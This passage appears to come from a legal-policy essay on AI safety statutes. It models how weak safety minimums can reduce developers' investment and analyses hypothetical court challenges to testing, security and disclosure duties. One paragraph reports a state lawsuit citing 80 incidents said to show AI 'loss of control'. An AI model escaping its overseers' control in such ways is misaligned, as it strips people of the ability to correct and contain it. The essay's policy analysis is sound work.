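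In the simplest version, the developer brings the model to a safety level *b*, and the product firm then raises it to a final level *s*. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. The cost of safety rises with the square of what each firm adds. If they split the revenue equally and every other constant is 1, their profits are:

developer: *s*/2 − *b*²

product firm: *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)²

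Without regulation, each firm adds safety until another unit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each firm stops at 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires the product firm to reach at least 0.40. This can reduce safety, even though the product is already safer than that. If the developer adds nothing, the product firm will still raise the level to 0.40 by itself, because it makes a small profit by doing so. The developer collects its share without spending anything and ends up better off than before.

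| Rule | Developer adds | Product firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Product firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, product firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A minimum somewhat above 0.50 makes it safer, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the product firm from giving up. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple model where both firms get a share of the revenue, some minimum makes the product less safe.

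Rules for both firms can leave everyone better off, as the last row shows. The firms could not achieve this with a promise, because once the developer had paid for its 0.50, the product firm would make more money by adding 0.25 than the 0.50 it had promised, and the developer would lose out. A legal minimum for each firm lets the developer rely on the product firm.

Laufer explained the limits of the result in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. The model is not an assessment of any existing law. By a "weak" rule, he means one at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. The result also requires a developer who was already paying for safety because customers valued it, since otherwise there would be no spending to withdraw.

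For the imaginary statute, the model is a good reason to keep a minimum requirement for the developer if the legislature also regulates product firms. It also shows a gap in the contribution test. If a court or agency measured the product firm's contribution by assuming that the developer would act as before, it would credit the rule for product firms with some benefit but miss how that rule had changed the developer's behavior.

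### A developer says one measure is useless alone

Suppose a developer challenges the testing requirement as irrational because a test has never stopped an attack. The premise is true, and the developer would win if the court applied standalone sufficiency. But an American court would almost certainly reject the argument under rational-basis review, which allows a legislature to address a problem one step at a time.

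The developer could make a better argument that testing adds nothing to the other three measures, because if monitoring will catch any misuse, there is no need to know in advance how dangerous the model is. The state can answer that the test results determine how strong the other measures must be. A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon needs much weaker filters and less security than one that can. If the agency must justify the cost of each rule, as the American pipeline regulator had to, it should estimate what the testing costs and how often the results lead developers to change something.

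The legislature can weaken the developer's case by stating each measure's own purpose in the statute. For instance, it could state that the purpose of testing is to identify specified dangerous abilities.

The challenge would be harder to answer if the statute also required developers to get government permission before release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses such a licensing system under American law. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold it, even if the First Amendment protects AI models or what they produce, provided it included proper procedural safeguards. They see administrative law as the larger obstacle, because a federal agency would need clear authority from Congress and its procedures might be too slow for such a fast-changing technology. The imaginary statute requires testing but not permission, so it avoids most of these difficulties.

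### A public-interest group says one measure is too weak

Suppose the agency's security rule requires developers to protect their model weights only against amateur thieves. A public-interest group sues the agency with evidence that professional gangs are trying to steal the weights. The group would first have to show that the weak rule harms its members, which is hard when the harm is a small risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

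If the challenger got past that, its chances would depend on the test. It would win too easily under standalone sufficiency, since even excellent security would not stop misuse by customers. It would lose under the contribution test, because protection against amateurs is better than none. Under a total-system standard, it would have to show that the four measures together leave too much risk, and the evidence would be in safety cases it may not be able to see.

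The group's most natural claim rests on minimum performance, but the statute sets no minimum level, and Nevada lost on that point in the Yucca Mountain case. The group's position is somewhat better than Nevada's because the hypothetical legislature listed four duties separately, so the agency cannot argue that strong filters excuse weak security.

The group's best argument would probably be that the agency failed to consider an important part of the problem, which is a fault under *State Farm*. An agency that ignored the evidence about gangs, or never asked whether the security staff and the monitors depended on the same computer system, would struggle to defend its rule. If the group won, the court should leave the weak rule in force while the agency wrote a stronger one, as American courts sometimes do, because striking it down at once would leave the weights with no legal protection.

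A government can also sue the developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The state could win such a case under minimum standards by proving that one safeguard fell short, but under a total-system standard it would have to prove that the remaining risk was too high. A long list of incidents would be some of the best evidence of that.

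### A speech challenge removes the disclosure duty

The duty to publish test results is the part of the statute most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it compels a company to speak. A court would probably uphold the duty if it treated the summary as factual commercial disclosure under *Zauderer*, but would be much more likely to strike it down under a stricter test.

Courts have so far reached different results. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the reports would reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material that allowed parody only with a prescribed label. But in March 2026 another federal judge in California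 refused to suspend a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. The AI company xAI had argued that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets. The judge was deciding only whether to block the law while the case continued, so the ruling does not settle those claims.

These cases suggest that the state should ask for facts rather than opinions. "The testers got dangerous instructions from the model in 3 of 200 attempts" is a fact. "The company considers the remaining risk of catastrophe acceptable" is closer to an opinion on a disputed subject, and a developer could plausibly object to publishing it. Safety cases contain both, so a duty to publish a whole safety case would be riskier than a duty to publish test results.

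If a court struck down the duty to publish, the rest of the statute would probably survive, because developers could still test, filter, guard the weights and monitor without telling the public anything. People outside the company who might have acted on the results, such as customers choosing a supplier or researchers looking for mistakes, would lose access to them. The legislature could recover much of the benefit by requiring developers to send the results to the agency in confidence, which would probably be easier to defend.

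Losing one requirement would weaken California's actual law more. If a court struck down only the duty to publish the safety framework, a developer would still have to follow the framework, but the public could no longer see what the developer had promised.
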